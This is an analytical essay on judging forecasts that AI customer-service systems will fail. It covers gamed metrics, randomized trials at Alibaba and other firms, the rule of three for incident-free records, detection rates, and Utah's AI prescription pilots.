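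Companies can lose customers without noticing. *Some Customers Would Rather Leave Without Saying Goodbye* (Ascarza, Netzer and Hardie, 2018) distinguishes "overt" churn, where a customer formally cancels, from "silent" churn, where the customer simply ignores the company. A count of cancelled accounts includes only overt churn. To test a forecast that customers will leave, a retailer would have to check whether they keep buying.

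The repeat-contact rate is a useful check on the other metrics, because a customer who comes back about the same problem probably didn't get it solved. But the rate depends on how long the company waits for repeat contacts. Fin's guide suggests asking suppliers how many customers return within 24 or 48 hours, while Wang and colleagues use seven days. If a chatbot promises a refund within ten days and the refund never arrives, the customer has no reason to return within any of these periods. Jake Moffatt had no reason to complain about Air Canada's chatbot until the airline refused his refund, so a survey at the end of that chat might well have produced a good rating.

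A repeat-contact rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison. In Wang and colleagues' data, which came mostly from chats handled by people, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. A company that reported 40% for its AI might be doing no worse than before, even though 40% looks bad on its own. Customers who have given up don't contact the company again, so the rate may miss the worst failures.

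### Steering towards the number

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. It matters here because managers, agents and suppliers can all improve the numbers used to judge them, sometimes at the customer's expense.

A manager whose bonus depends on the containment rate can raise it by making humans harder to reach. Suppose 1,000 customers use a chatbot and 300 of them ask for a person, so the containment rate is 70%. The manager then moves the "speak to an agent" button into a submenu, and 120 of the 300 give up looking for it. Containment rises to 82%, even though the chatbot hasn't improved and 120 customers didn't get the human help they would have had before.

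Human agents face similar pressures. An agent judged on chats per hour can take on several at once. *When More Is Less*, a study of server logs, chat transcripts and customer surveys from a large American service firm, found that this multitasking led to longer delays during chats and fewer solved problems, both of which lowered customer satisfaction. Some companies try to offset the incentive. Alibaba, for example, multiplied workers' pay per chat by a bonus for quality.

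Charging per resolution can give a supplier a reason to have its AI answer when it would do better to ask a question. Intercom, for example, charges 99 cents if a customer goes silent after Fin gives an answer, but nothing if the customer goes silent after Fin asks a clarifying question. There is no evidence that Intercom makes Fin answer too soon, and it would lose business if Fin's answers became noticeably worse. The charge also gives Intercom a good reason to solve more problems. A buyer can't tell from the resolution rate alone which incentive is stronger.

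One defence is to judge people on two measures that are hard to game at the same time. In the containment example, some of the 120 customers who gave up would contact the company again the next day, so a manager also judged on repeat contacts would gain less from hiding the button. The manager could still gain from customers who never came back.

### What researchers measure

Few academic studies seem to measure what companies leave out. A review by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues supports this. It found technical measures in 83% of the papers it covered, though some of its figures should be interpreted with caution.

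Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reviewed 84 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 that evaluated AI agents. They found that 53% of the papers used at least one measure related to safety or governance, such as compliance. 30% used at least one human-centred measure, such as trust or satisfaction, and 30% used at least one economic measure, such as cost savings. Only 15% used both technical and human-centred measures.

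The search terms probably favoured technical papers, since researchers who interview frustrated customers are less likely to write about "benchmarks". But the review counted a paper as human-centred if it included even one satisfaction question, so it may overstate how seriously researchers study customers.

The percentages that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report are also hard to reconcile. They say 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers emphasised technical benchmarks. If those two groups make up the whole sample, the overall share must be between 87% and 96%, not 83%. Likewise, the overall human-centred share must be between 34% and 57%, not 30%. The percentages may refer to different sets of papers. Technical measures are the most common in all the figures, so the general finding probably holds, but the exact shares are unreliable.

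The review's most quotable claim about customer service is much weaker: that repeat contacts, abandoned shopping carts and Net Promoter Scores, which measure how willing customers are to recommend a company, "routinely worsen by 15–40%" after retailers introduce AI agents. The source cited is a McKinsey report, *The economic potential of generative AI*, about how much the technology could add to the economy. The review doesn't identify the retailers, the period or the basis for comparison. It would also be surprising if three such different measures all worsened by the same range. Until someone finds the underlying data, the figure shouldn't count as evidence of harm or as proof that a forecast of worse service has come true.

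The same passage contains a figure favorable to AI that is no better supported. According to the review, retail AI agents often cut handling time by 70–80% in early testing, but the paper it cites, *Increasing customer service efficiency through artificial intelligence chatbot* (De Andrade and Tumelero, 2022), is about a Brazilian commercial bank.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose correcting the imbalance with a weighted total of four scores: technical performance, human factors, stability over time and fit with the setting. In their example, they give human factors a weight of 25%, so a system with perfect marks for everything else and zero for its treatment of people would still score 0.75 out of 1. Keeping the four scores separate is more useful for judging a failure forecast.

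### What the metrics are good for

Despite these problems, a company's metrics have strengths. Its logs cover every contact, while a newspaper might report three bad conversations out of 3 million. The metrics are also available quickly, so if a new system can't identify customers or crashes under heavy demand, waiting times and transfers to humans will show it within days.

This makes the metrics useful for refuting forecasts of immediate collapse. Suppose a critic had predicted that Salesforce's support would break down within a year of giving routine questions to AI. If it had, business customers who depend on the software would probably have opened far more cases with human staff, but the caseload fell. Salesforce also began offering live chat in seven languages, which it had never managed before. Ferrazzi and Smith report that satisfaction held up too, but don't give the scores.

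Some of the gains are also hard to dismiss. L'Oréal's advisers issue the same discount codes as before, but faster, and they can still notice mistakes. Easy contacts and silent customers can't explain the time saved. If an AI system correctly tells someone at 3 a.m. where their parcel is, that person doesn't have to wait until morning, and the company has probably paid less for the answer.

A biased score can still help show whether service is changing if the bias stays the same. A satisfaction score of 80% might be far from the truth, but if it falls to 70% while the survey, the response rate and the mix of contacts stay the same, service has probably become worse. Zendesk's new formula shows that changing the definition can spoil such comparisons, so companies should publish the definition next to the score.

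Most of the biases described here make automation look better than it is, so bad results deserve more weight than good ones. If a company gives its AI the easiest contacts, counts customers who stop replying as resolved, and still reports a falling resolution rate, that is strong evidence that the AI is failing. A rising rate under the same conditions is much weaker evidence of success, because the company could have raised it by making the button for reaching a person harder to find.

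## What experiments with a comparison group have found

If a company's metrics improve after it introduces an AI system, that alone doesn't show whether the AI caused the improvement. Suppose a retailer launches a chatbot in January and the average chat becomes 10% shorter. By then the Christmas returns are over, and the agents who joined in November have learned the job. Either change could have caused the whole improvement, or could be hiding an increase in chat length caused by the chatbot.

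Researchers usually pick some workers or customers at random, give only them the AI, and use the others as a comparison group. Holidays, faulty products and changes to the survey then affect both groups alike. If chats become 10% shorter with the AI and 8% shorter without it, the AI accounts for about two percentage points of the drop. Random selection matters because managers might otherwise give a new tool to their best or worst agents. The groups can still differ by chance, so researchers also check whether the gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

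### An AI agent that answers customers

Alibaba ran an experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, its main online marketplace. Wang and colleagues, one of whom works for Alibaba, analysed 680,676 chats involving 647 workers. For the first two weeks, people handled every chat. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent while the other 345 kept handling chats themselves.

The AI handled only standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of chats. A worker could watch each of its chats and take over at any time. Software handed the chat to the worker if the customer seemed frustrated or wanted something the AI couldn't do. These workers still handled all their other chats themselves. Alibaba labelled eligible chats in both groups, so the researchers could compare the AI's chats with similar ones handled by people.

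| Chats | Share of total | Duration | Repeat contacts within seven days | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the AI | 5.8% | 15% shorter | No clear change (+2.3 points) | −0.41 |
| Not eligible | 94.2% | 2% shorter | No clear change (+0.2 points) | +0.09 |
| All | 100% | 3% shorter | No clear change (+0.3 points) | No clear change (+0.06) |

(Wang and colleagues give the fall in duration for eligible chats as 16.8%, but this is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to about 15%.)

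A fall of 0.41 is large, about the same as if one customer in ten gave one star instead of five. But a manager who looked only at the figures for all chats would have seen faster service and no harm to ratings, because eligible chats made up only 5.8% of the total and ratings for the other chats rose slightly. Weighting the two effects by their share of chats gives 0.058 × (−0.412) + 0.942 × 0.091 = +0.06, which matches the overall estimate.

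The improvement in the other chats seems to be a real benefit of the AI. Supervising workers switched away from these chats less often, probably because the AI had taken some of their load. Alibaba's quality bonus may also have given them a reason to concentrate on these chats, since Wang and colleagues describe pay for eligible chats only in terms of volume.

A forecast that automation would lower Taobao's ratings came true for the customers who dealt with the AI, but not for customers as a whole. That overall result might not hold if more chats were automated. If the effect on each kind of chat stayed the same, the average rating would start to fall once eligible chats made up more than about 18% of the total. The effects would probably change, though, because the AI would have to take harder requests.

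The AI may have left slightly more problems unsolved, although the daily analysis found no clear change in repeat contacts. For eligible chats, the margin of error in that analysis runs from a fall of about half a percentage point to a rise of about five points. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by the hour instead, they estimated a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

### Which of the AI's chats went badly

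To find out where the ratings fell, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar ones that people had handled.

The AI finished 35% of these chats alone. Those it finished alone took about half as long as the matched human chats and led to no more repeat contacts, but customers rated them 0.86 points lower. A company would normally count them as contained, and probably as resolved. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the AI communicated, since it seems to have solved their problems about as often as human agents did.

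In another 44%, the software called in a worker because the AI couldn't handle the request. These chats took about a fifth longer than the matched human ones, but their ratings were no worse. In 9%, the software called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated. Ratings for these chats were 0.93 points lower, and repeat contacts were six percentage points higher. The workers also wrote fewer messages and offered less specific solutions, perhaps because they thought the customer could not be won back. In the remaining 12%, workers stepped in on their own initiative, usually earlier, and ratings were 0.52 points lower.

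These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main experiment because Wang and colleagues matched chats on how they began, including the topic and the tone of the customer's first message, but grouped them by what happened later. Chats in which the customer became frustrated would look worse than average even if a person had handled them. Chats that the AI finished alone should look better than average, because that group leaves out the chats in which something visibly went wrong, so their low ratings are harder to dismiss.

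### AI that advises human agents

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Alibaba ran earlier in 2024 with 5,940 human agents, all in their first year. From 23 January to 19 February, a randomly chosen 2,895 of them had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it. These agents could send, edit or ignore each suggestion, and they used a suggestion in about 22% of chats.

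Ni and colleagues report both the raw change among agents with the assistant and the effect they estimated by comparing those agents with the others.

| Measure | Raw change, before → during | Effect of having the assistant | Effect of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 41.2 → 38.6 seconds (−6%) | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Chat duration | 534 → 508 seconds (−5%) | −1.1% | −4.1% |
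| Average rating (1 to 5) | 3.16 → 3.27 (+0.11) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ratings of one or two stars | 43% → 40% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contacts within three days | 39% → 39% | No clear change | No clear change |

Alibaba's assistant shortened chats by only about 1%, although the company could truthfully have announced that chats became 5% shorter after it introduced the assistant. Most of the remaining fall would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because new agents were getting better at the job or because customers had different problems around the Lunar New Year. The gap is approximate because the raw figures average over agents slightly differently. But the raw figures slightly understate how much the assistant sped up the identification of problems.

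The last column gives the estimated effect of an agent going from never using the suggestions to always using them. Ni and colleagues calculated it by dividing the effect of having the assistant by the increase in use it produced. For ratings, this is 0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.18. A supplier might advertise this larger effect, but a company whose agents ignore most suggestions should expect the smaller effect of having the assistant.

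Ratings rose when the AI advised agents and fell when it dealt with customers itself. This fits the idea that human agents can filter out poor answers and phrase good ones more tactfully. But the two experiments also differed in their months, workers and kinds of request, which could explain part of the contrast. The assistant did not reduce repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues point out that it didn't change what Alibaba's rules allowed agents to offer, so a customer who wasn't entitled to a refund still didn't get one, even if the agent explained this quickly and politely.

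The average effect also concealed differences between agents. Ni and colleagues sorted them into fifths by their earlier ratings. The assistant seemed to raise ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lower them by 0.28 in the highest. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since agents tend to return to their usual ratings after an unusually bad or good month, with or without AI. A comparison with equally unlucky agents who lacked the assistant would remove this effect. But the estimated gain for the lowest fifth is almost identical to their raw improvement of 0.80, so the analysis may not have removed much of it.

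There is better evidence that the assistant made the best agents slightly worse. Their customers' repeat contacts, which Ni and colleagues hadn't used to sort agents, rose by 0.9 percentage points. When these agents used the assistant, they also spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), an earlier study, found a similar pattern among 5,172 support agents at a large American software firm. The firm introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents solved 15% more problems per hour with the assistant. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the most skilled sped up only a little and had slightly worse conversations. Average customer satisfaction hardly changed.

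Apart from a randomized pilot with about 50 agents, the software firm gave agents the assistant at different times, but not at random. The researchers compared agents who already had it with those who didn't yet. Simply comparing agents with and without the assistant would have overstated its effect. Agents with it solved 2.5 problems an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 solved by agents who never received it, but they had already been solving 2.0 an hour beforehand. Their own improvement of about 25% fell to 15% once the researchers allowed for growing experience and changes over time.

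### Comparing an AI agent with an older one

A company can run a sound experiment but choose the wrong comparison for its AI. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe five AI agents at their employer, the Brazilian digital bank Nubank. They tested new versions of the agents against older ones on real customers, using a Net Promoter Score collected straight after each support contact.

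| AI agent's subject | Score gain over the older version | Change in share resolved without a human | Score compared with expert humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Explaining products | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

(All figures are in percentage points.)

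The new version of the AI improved most in debt management, where it has to work out repayment plans for customers who have fallen behind on payments. Its score there rose by 40 points but was still 23.6 points below the human score, the largest remaining gap. If the human score stayed the same, the older version was about 64 points below it. A press release could accurately cite the 40-point gain while a critic cited the 23.6-point gap.

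The older versions were sometimes easy to beat. The first card-delivery agent could search help articles and transfer customers to a person, but it couldn't track a card or order a replacement. The 37-point improvement over it shows that Nubank's engineers made progress, but not that customers were better off than they would have been with a human agent, which is what most failure forecasts are about.

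The gap between the AI's score and the humans' score bears more directly on that question, but Gupta and colleagues measured the two scores separately and didn't assign customers to the AI or a human at random. The AI also hands over conversations it can't manage, so the gap might be wider if both handled the same mix of cases. Gupta and colleagues warn that a company can raise its AI's score by passing more of the difficult customers to humans. This doesn't seem to explain Nubank's gains, since the AI also resolved a larger share of problems without a human in four of the five subjects.

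### What a short trial can't detect

Alibaba tested its AI agent for 17 days and its AI assistant for four weeks, long enough to detect a fall in ratings but too short to learn whether dissatisfied customers buy less over the following year. In both cases Alibaba gave the AI to all its workers the day after the trial ended. This left no comparison group, so the experiments could not show whether the AI caused any later decline in service. A trial of this size can also easily miss rare harms. The AI agent's group had only 11,507 eligible chats, so a serious error that occurs once in 50,000 chats would probably not have appeared.

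These experiments can also miss slow changes in workers' skills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some reassuring evidence that when the assistant went offline, agents who had used it still performed better than they had before it arrived. But the researchers describe their results as medium-run effects at one firm, and they raise a longer-term concern. The best agents followed the AI's suggestions more and more, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. If these agents contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the AI will have less to learn from.

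None of these experiments tested what happens when a company lays off its customer service workers. At Alibaba, workers took over 65% of the AI agent's matched chats. The trial therefore tested an AI with plenty of human support, and the modest effect on overall ratings depended on those workers having time for the other chats. Chats became only 3% shorter overall. A company that used this result to justify cutting a fifth of its human agents would be doing something Alibaba never tried, and frustrated customers might then wait a long time for someone to take over.

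Keeping a comparison group after the trial, as the imaginary retailer does with a tenth of its refund requests, would help a company notice harms that appear more slowly. But the comparison can mislead if the most experienced agents leave, because the AI's ratings could then catch up with the human ones as the human service gets worse.

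## How much a record without serious incidents proves

Even Alibaba's trial was too small to rule out rare but serious errors. Many companies have no trial to cite and instead say that their AI has served thousands of customers and nothing terrible has happened. Such a record is stronger evidence against a predicted failure the more cases someone checked and the more likely the check was to find a serious harm.

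### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of an AI system's chats and find no serious harm. The true rate could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If each chat has a probability p of causing serious harm, and the chats are independent, the chance that all n of them are harmless is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

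p ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", if n cases have produced no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming that no patient had died or suffered complications in their series of keyhole operations. The paper credits the rule to the statistician Hanley and applies it to samples of more than 30.

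For 10,000 chats without a serious incident, the upper bound is 0.03%. At that rate, 690 customers would be seriously harmed over 2.3 million chats, the number Klarna reported for its assistant's first month.

The figure of 690 people harmed is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true number could be zero. The next table shows that a clean record barely helps distinguish a rate of zero from a very low one.

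| True rate of serious harm | Chance that 10,000 chats contain none |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 3,333 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| Zero | 100% |

If 10,000 checked chats contain no serious harm, a critic who predicted one case per 1,000 chats is almost certainly wrong. The same record barely tests a prediction of one per 100,000. A manager who initially thought that rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 were equally likely should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 71%.

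*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for being pessimistic, especially when people combine several bounds. If 10,000 chats contained no privacy breach and no dangerous advice, the upper bound for each harm is 0.03%, and adding the two gives 0.06%. But none of the chats contained either harm, so the bound for a chat containing either one is still 0.03%.

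### Harms that nobody records

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers notice every serious harm. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of harms that occurred which anyone recorded. Among n chats, the expected number of recorded harms is n × p × d, so the upper bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd)

| Detection rate | Upper bound after 10,000 chats with no recorded harm | Equivalent in 2.3 million chats |
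|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 690 |
| 50% | 0.06% | 1,380 |
| 10% | 0.3% | 6,900 |
| 1% | 3% | 69,000 |

A company that waits for complaints or lawsuits could easily be near the bottom of this table. Moffatt v. Air Canada became public only because Jake Moffatt saved a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, kept writing to the airline after it refused the refund, and then filed a claim. Nobody outside Air Canada knows how many other passengers received the same answer, paid the full fare and gave up, and the airline may not know either.

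Suppose half of the passengers who lost money this way asked for a refund, a fifth of those kept arguing after a refusal, and a tenth of those filed a claim. The detection rate would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%. An airline with no rulings against it after 10,000 chats could then rule out only harm rates above 3%.

Companies can measure their detection rate. A manager could mix 50 chats containing known serious errors into the reviewers' pile. If the reviewers flagged 40, their detection rate would be about 80%, and the bound after 10,000 clean chats would be about 0.04%. To estimate how many errors customers report, the company could review a random sample of chats. If the AI wrongly refused refunds to 20 of those customers and only two complained, customers report roughly a tenth of such errors.

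### When past cases are a poor guide

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, part of a business statistics textbook, points out that the rule of three requires cases to be independent and the probability of failure to be constant. Customer service often meets neither condition.

One fault can affect many chats. Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 chats about 100 company policies, and it gets each policy either right for everyone or wrong for everyone. Those chats amount to only 100 independent tests. If the system gets all 100 policies right, the upper bound on the share of the company's other policies it gets wrong is 3%, and an error about just one of them could mislead thousands of people.

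The probability of harm also changes when the customers or their questions change. A clean record on parcel tracking in June is weak evidence that the system will handle disputed refunds safely after Christmas. Strictly, the company should start counting again whenever it changes the AI model, the policies or the kinds of request the system accepts, although a minor software update may not matter.

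Deliberate misuse is harder to predict from past cases, because attackers look for weaknesses that ordinary customers haven't stumbled on. One example is a Utah pilot in which an AI system from a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. About three months after the launch, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. Even if that is true, the system may still be exposed to someone who finds a way around the safeguards and shares it.

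The Doctronic record has another weakness as evidence about AI. A licensed practitioner still had to approve every request during those three months, so the good record reflects the work of both the AI and the practitioner.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a second kind of pilot, in which an AI system from Nolla Health diagnoses mild to moderate acne in adults and prescribes creams and other topical treatments. The pilot is a useful example, even though it isn't customer service, because the company has stated how many patients the AI must treat before physicians check it less. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that physicians would review the AI's work in three stages, and *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) gives the numbers. The last column of the table below applies the rule of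 three.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Upper bound if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician checks 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Depends on the sample |

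(KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as the *next* 500 or so patients. If the total were 600, the bound would be 0.5%.)

Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval to move to the next stage. But having no adverse events among the first 100 patients would be weak evidence about the AI alone, because two physicians will have had a chance to stop each bad prescription. The physicians' disagreements with the AI are better evidence of its own error rate. The second stage is the first test of sending the AI's prescriptions straight to patients.

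Some safeguards will get far fewer tests than the number of patients suggests. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the AI must also never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks a prescription or sends the case to a physician, for example because the patient is pregnant. If only five of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the AI stops all five, the upper bound on its failure rate for pregnant patients is 45%. (The rule of three is too crude for five cases, so this figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5).)

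In the third stage, the evidence could grow more slowly even as the number of patients rises. If Nolla treats 1,000 people, a physician will check about 100 at random. A patient given an unsuitable cream that does nothing may have no side effect to report, so if the physician finds no errors of that kind in the sample, the upper bound on their rate is again 3%. The pilot should be better at detecting harms that patients notice, because Nolla checks in with them every week and they can message a physician at any time.

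Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If all of those were correct, independent and typical of real patients, the bound would be 0.03%. But Fadul gave no error rate, and live patients may take worse photographs or leave out part of their medical history.

Utah hasn't treated any of these numbers as final proof. A severe adverse event brings back full physician review. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months, states that it is not an endorsement, and bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The liability condition should also make harm easier to detect, because injured patients keep a reason to report it.

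### A critical-error rate of 0.7%

A company that finds a few serious errors in a random sample knows more than one that has received no complaints. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent at their company, T-Tech, that answers questions about a customer referral programme. For eight days, the company randomly assigned customers to the new agent or to an older scripted bot. Trained assessors then looked for critical errors in 722 randomly chosen segments of the new agent's conversations.

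They found a critical-error rate of 0.7%, or about five segments, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 1.6%. T-Tech had decided to accept any rate below 5%, so the agent passed comfortably. If each segment represents one contact, a million contacts would contain about 7,000 critical errors, and plausibly from 3,000 to 16,000. An agent just under the 5% limit would make nearly 50,000.

Most of these errors would have gone unseen without the review. The new agent handled 17,745 conversations in the test. At the rate found in the review, it made roughly 120 critical errors, of which the assessors saw about five.

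The satisfaction score could not have revealed the critical errors either. It averaged 4.38 for the new agent and 4.45 for the old bot, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the scale runs from one to five and every customer affected by a critical error gave one star instead of five, the average would fall by only about 0.03 (0.007 × 4).

The review's assessors did not know which system had written each answer, and an error counted only if at least three of the five chose the same category. The three-vote rule prevents one harsh assessor from inflating the rate, but it can also miss errors that are hard to spot. If each assessor independently had a 60% chance of noticing a given error, at least three would notice it 68% of the time, and the true rate would be about 1% rather than the measured 0.7%.

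A report of "no incidents" can leave out many errors, as T-Tech's results after launch show. Stoianov and colleagues report no operational incidents in about five weeks of monitoring. They write this in a passage about response times, so they probably mean outages and similar failures. In the first 25 days of that period, assessors recorded errors in 1,644 of the 13,615 consultations they reviewed, or 12%. Many of these errors may have been minor, and Stoianov and colleagues warn against reading the figure as a critical-error rate.

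The company documents and records that the agent relies on may be wrong or incomplete. An assessor who checked a wrong answer against the same faulty document would probably approve it, no matter how many customers had received it.

### Why small harms may not predict large ones

A company with few serious incidents to count might track common problems instead, hoping that fewer complaints and repeat contacts mean a lower risk of disaster. BP made a similar assumption before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005. A panel chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had relied mainly on personal injury rates to judge process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks) at its US refineries. The panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

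The two kinds of harm have different causes. Better gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls, but they don't stop operators from overfilling a tower with flammable liquid. Injury rates were still useful for preventing ordinary injuries, but BP was wrong to draw conclusions about explosions from them.

An AI system can become more polite and quicker at tracking parcels while a flaw in its access controls still lets one customer see another's account. Repeat contacts would fall, but the risk of a privacy breach would stay the same. When small and large harms share a cause, the small ones are a useful warning. For example, a faulty exchange-rate table might produce hundreds of refunds that are wrong by a few dollars before it produces one that is wrong by thousands.

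A manager worried about a particular disaster needs evidence about its causes. Near misses help, such as when a staff member stops an attempt to get into someone else's account. Deliberate tests help too. If one ordinary chat in 100,000 involves a medical emergency, 10,000 ordinary chats may contain none, so a clean record shows almost nothing about how the AI would respond to one. Testers could create 1,000 simulated emergencies in an afternoon. If the AI handled them all safely, the upper bound on its failure rate in such emergencies would be 0.3%, provided the tests resembled real ones.

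### Weighing harms by their cost

Counting serious and minor errors equally would also mislead a company about which ones matter most. *Expected loss* corrects for this by multiplying the probability of each harm by its cost. The figures below are invented and assume a million contacts.

| Harm | Rate | Cases | Cost per case | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer has to ask again | 10% | 100,000 | $3 | $300,000 |
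| Customer receives the wrong refund | 0.7% | 7,000 | $50 | $350,000 |
| Company exposes private financial records | 0.001% | 10 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

The privacy breaches account for 0.01% of the cases but about 60% of the expected loss. A review of 10,000 chats would most likely include none of them.

If a harm costs L and is detected with probability d, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3L/(nd) on the expected loss per contact after n contacts without a recorded case. With 10,000 chats and perfect detection, the bound for a $50 refund error is 1.5 cents per contact, which most companies would accept. For a $100,000 breach, it is $30 per contact, more than the whole conversation is likely to be worth. Lowering that bound to $1 would take 300,000 fully checked chats without a breach.

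This is a reason to demand longer records where mistakes are more dangerous. In another Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, clinicians must check the first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. Clean records of those sizes would give bounds of 1.2% and 0.3%, tighter than the 3% and 0.6% for acne treatments. Renewing a prescription is simpler than starting one, but a mistake with a psychiatric drug could do far more damage than a mistake with an acne cream.

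Expected loss is a limited guide. A company can refund money but can't reverse a death, so people who accept many small losses may reasonably refuse a small chance of a fatal one. Expected loss also doesn't show who bears the losses. The company may keep the savings while a few customers suffer the worst losses.

### Human agents also make mistakes

Supporters of automation can fairly object that nobody demands a perfect record from human agents. If T-Tech's agent makes 7,000 critical errors in a million contacts, it has prevented 3,000 if human agents would have made 10,000, but added 5,000 if they would have made only 2,000. Judging a forecast that automation will increase serious errors therefore requires comparing the AI's error rate with the rate for human agents.

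Stoianov and colleagues don't report a critical-error rate for people. They compare the new agent, which made at least one error of any kind in 9.3% of reviewed interactions, with the older bot, which did so in 25.9%. They also found that about a quarter of the factual claims in human agents' replies lacked full support in the documents and records available to the AI. This isn't a human error rate, because people could consult customer records that the AI couldn't see.

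Human judgement is an imperfect standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription in the pilot's first five months. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed that request and usually disagreed with it. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Counting every initial disagreement as an AI error would therefore give an error rate of about 9%, compared with about 3% after the second opinion. But Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and the sample was small.

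A fair comparison also needs the same detection rate for the AI and for human agents. An AI chat leaves a complete transcript, whereas a human agent's bad advice on an unrecorded phone call may leave only the customer's memory. Reviewers could therefore find more errors by the AI simply because they have more to read. The bias can favor the AI if supervisors listen to their staff's calls every week but rarely read the AI's chats.

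Even a fair comparison needs a very large sample when the harms are rare. If reviewers find no serious harm in 10,000 AI chats and none in 10,000 human ones, either could still be more dangerous than the other by up to 3 serious harms per 10,000 chats. If people cause serious harm in one chat in 10,000 and the AI causes it in two, a company would need to check about 235,000 chats of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small retailer might not handle that many in several years.

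## When the predicted failure is supposed to come later

A company could check every chat for a year, find no serious harm, and still have a serious failure later. Some failures take time to develop, and others depend on an event that hasn't happened yet. A critic can reasonably answer a good first year with "give it time", but could repeat that answer forever. Anyone judging the prediction therefore needs to know how long the harm should take to appear and which signs should appear before it.

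### Why the harm may come late

When a call centre loses its experienced agents, customers may notice nothing at first. The agents' knowledge remains for a while in help articles and in AI systems that learned from their chats. It goes out of date as products and policies change, and fewer people are left who can correct it. Many companies shrink their teams by not replacing people who leave, so the loss will often be gradual. One early sign is that agents less often solve a particular type of hard problem, such as a disputed refund, at the first attempt. The company should track the same type throughout, because agents' overall first-attempt success rate will fall anyway as the AI takes the easy contacts.

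Customers may also want to leave before they can. Suppose a phone company has only two-year contracts, with start dates spread evenly over time. Six months after it automates its service, a quarter of the contracts have ended. Even if every customer hated the AI, three-quarters of them could not yet have left without paying a penalty. Customers who turn off automatic renewal or ask how to transfer their number give an earlier warning. A competitor's price cut could also lead customers to do these things, so the company still needs a comparison group.

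Legal claims are slower because they take time to decide. Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022, and the tribunal ruled 15 months later. A company that launched a similar chatbot in January 2023 could have ended the year with no rulings against it because the first claims were still in progress. The early sign is the number of customers who ask for their money back and quote the AI's answer as the reason, which the company's complaints department would have seen before any ruling.

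### A missing fallback and the September 2026 outages

A company with too few people to take over from its AI may have no trouble until the AI stops working. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

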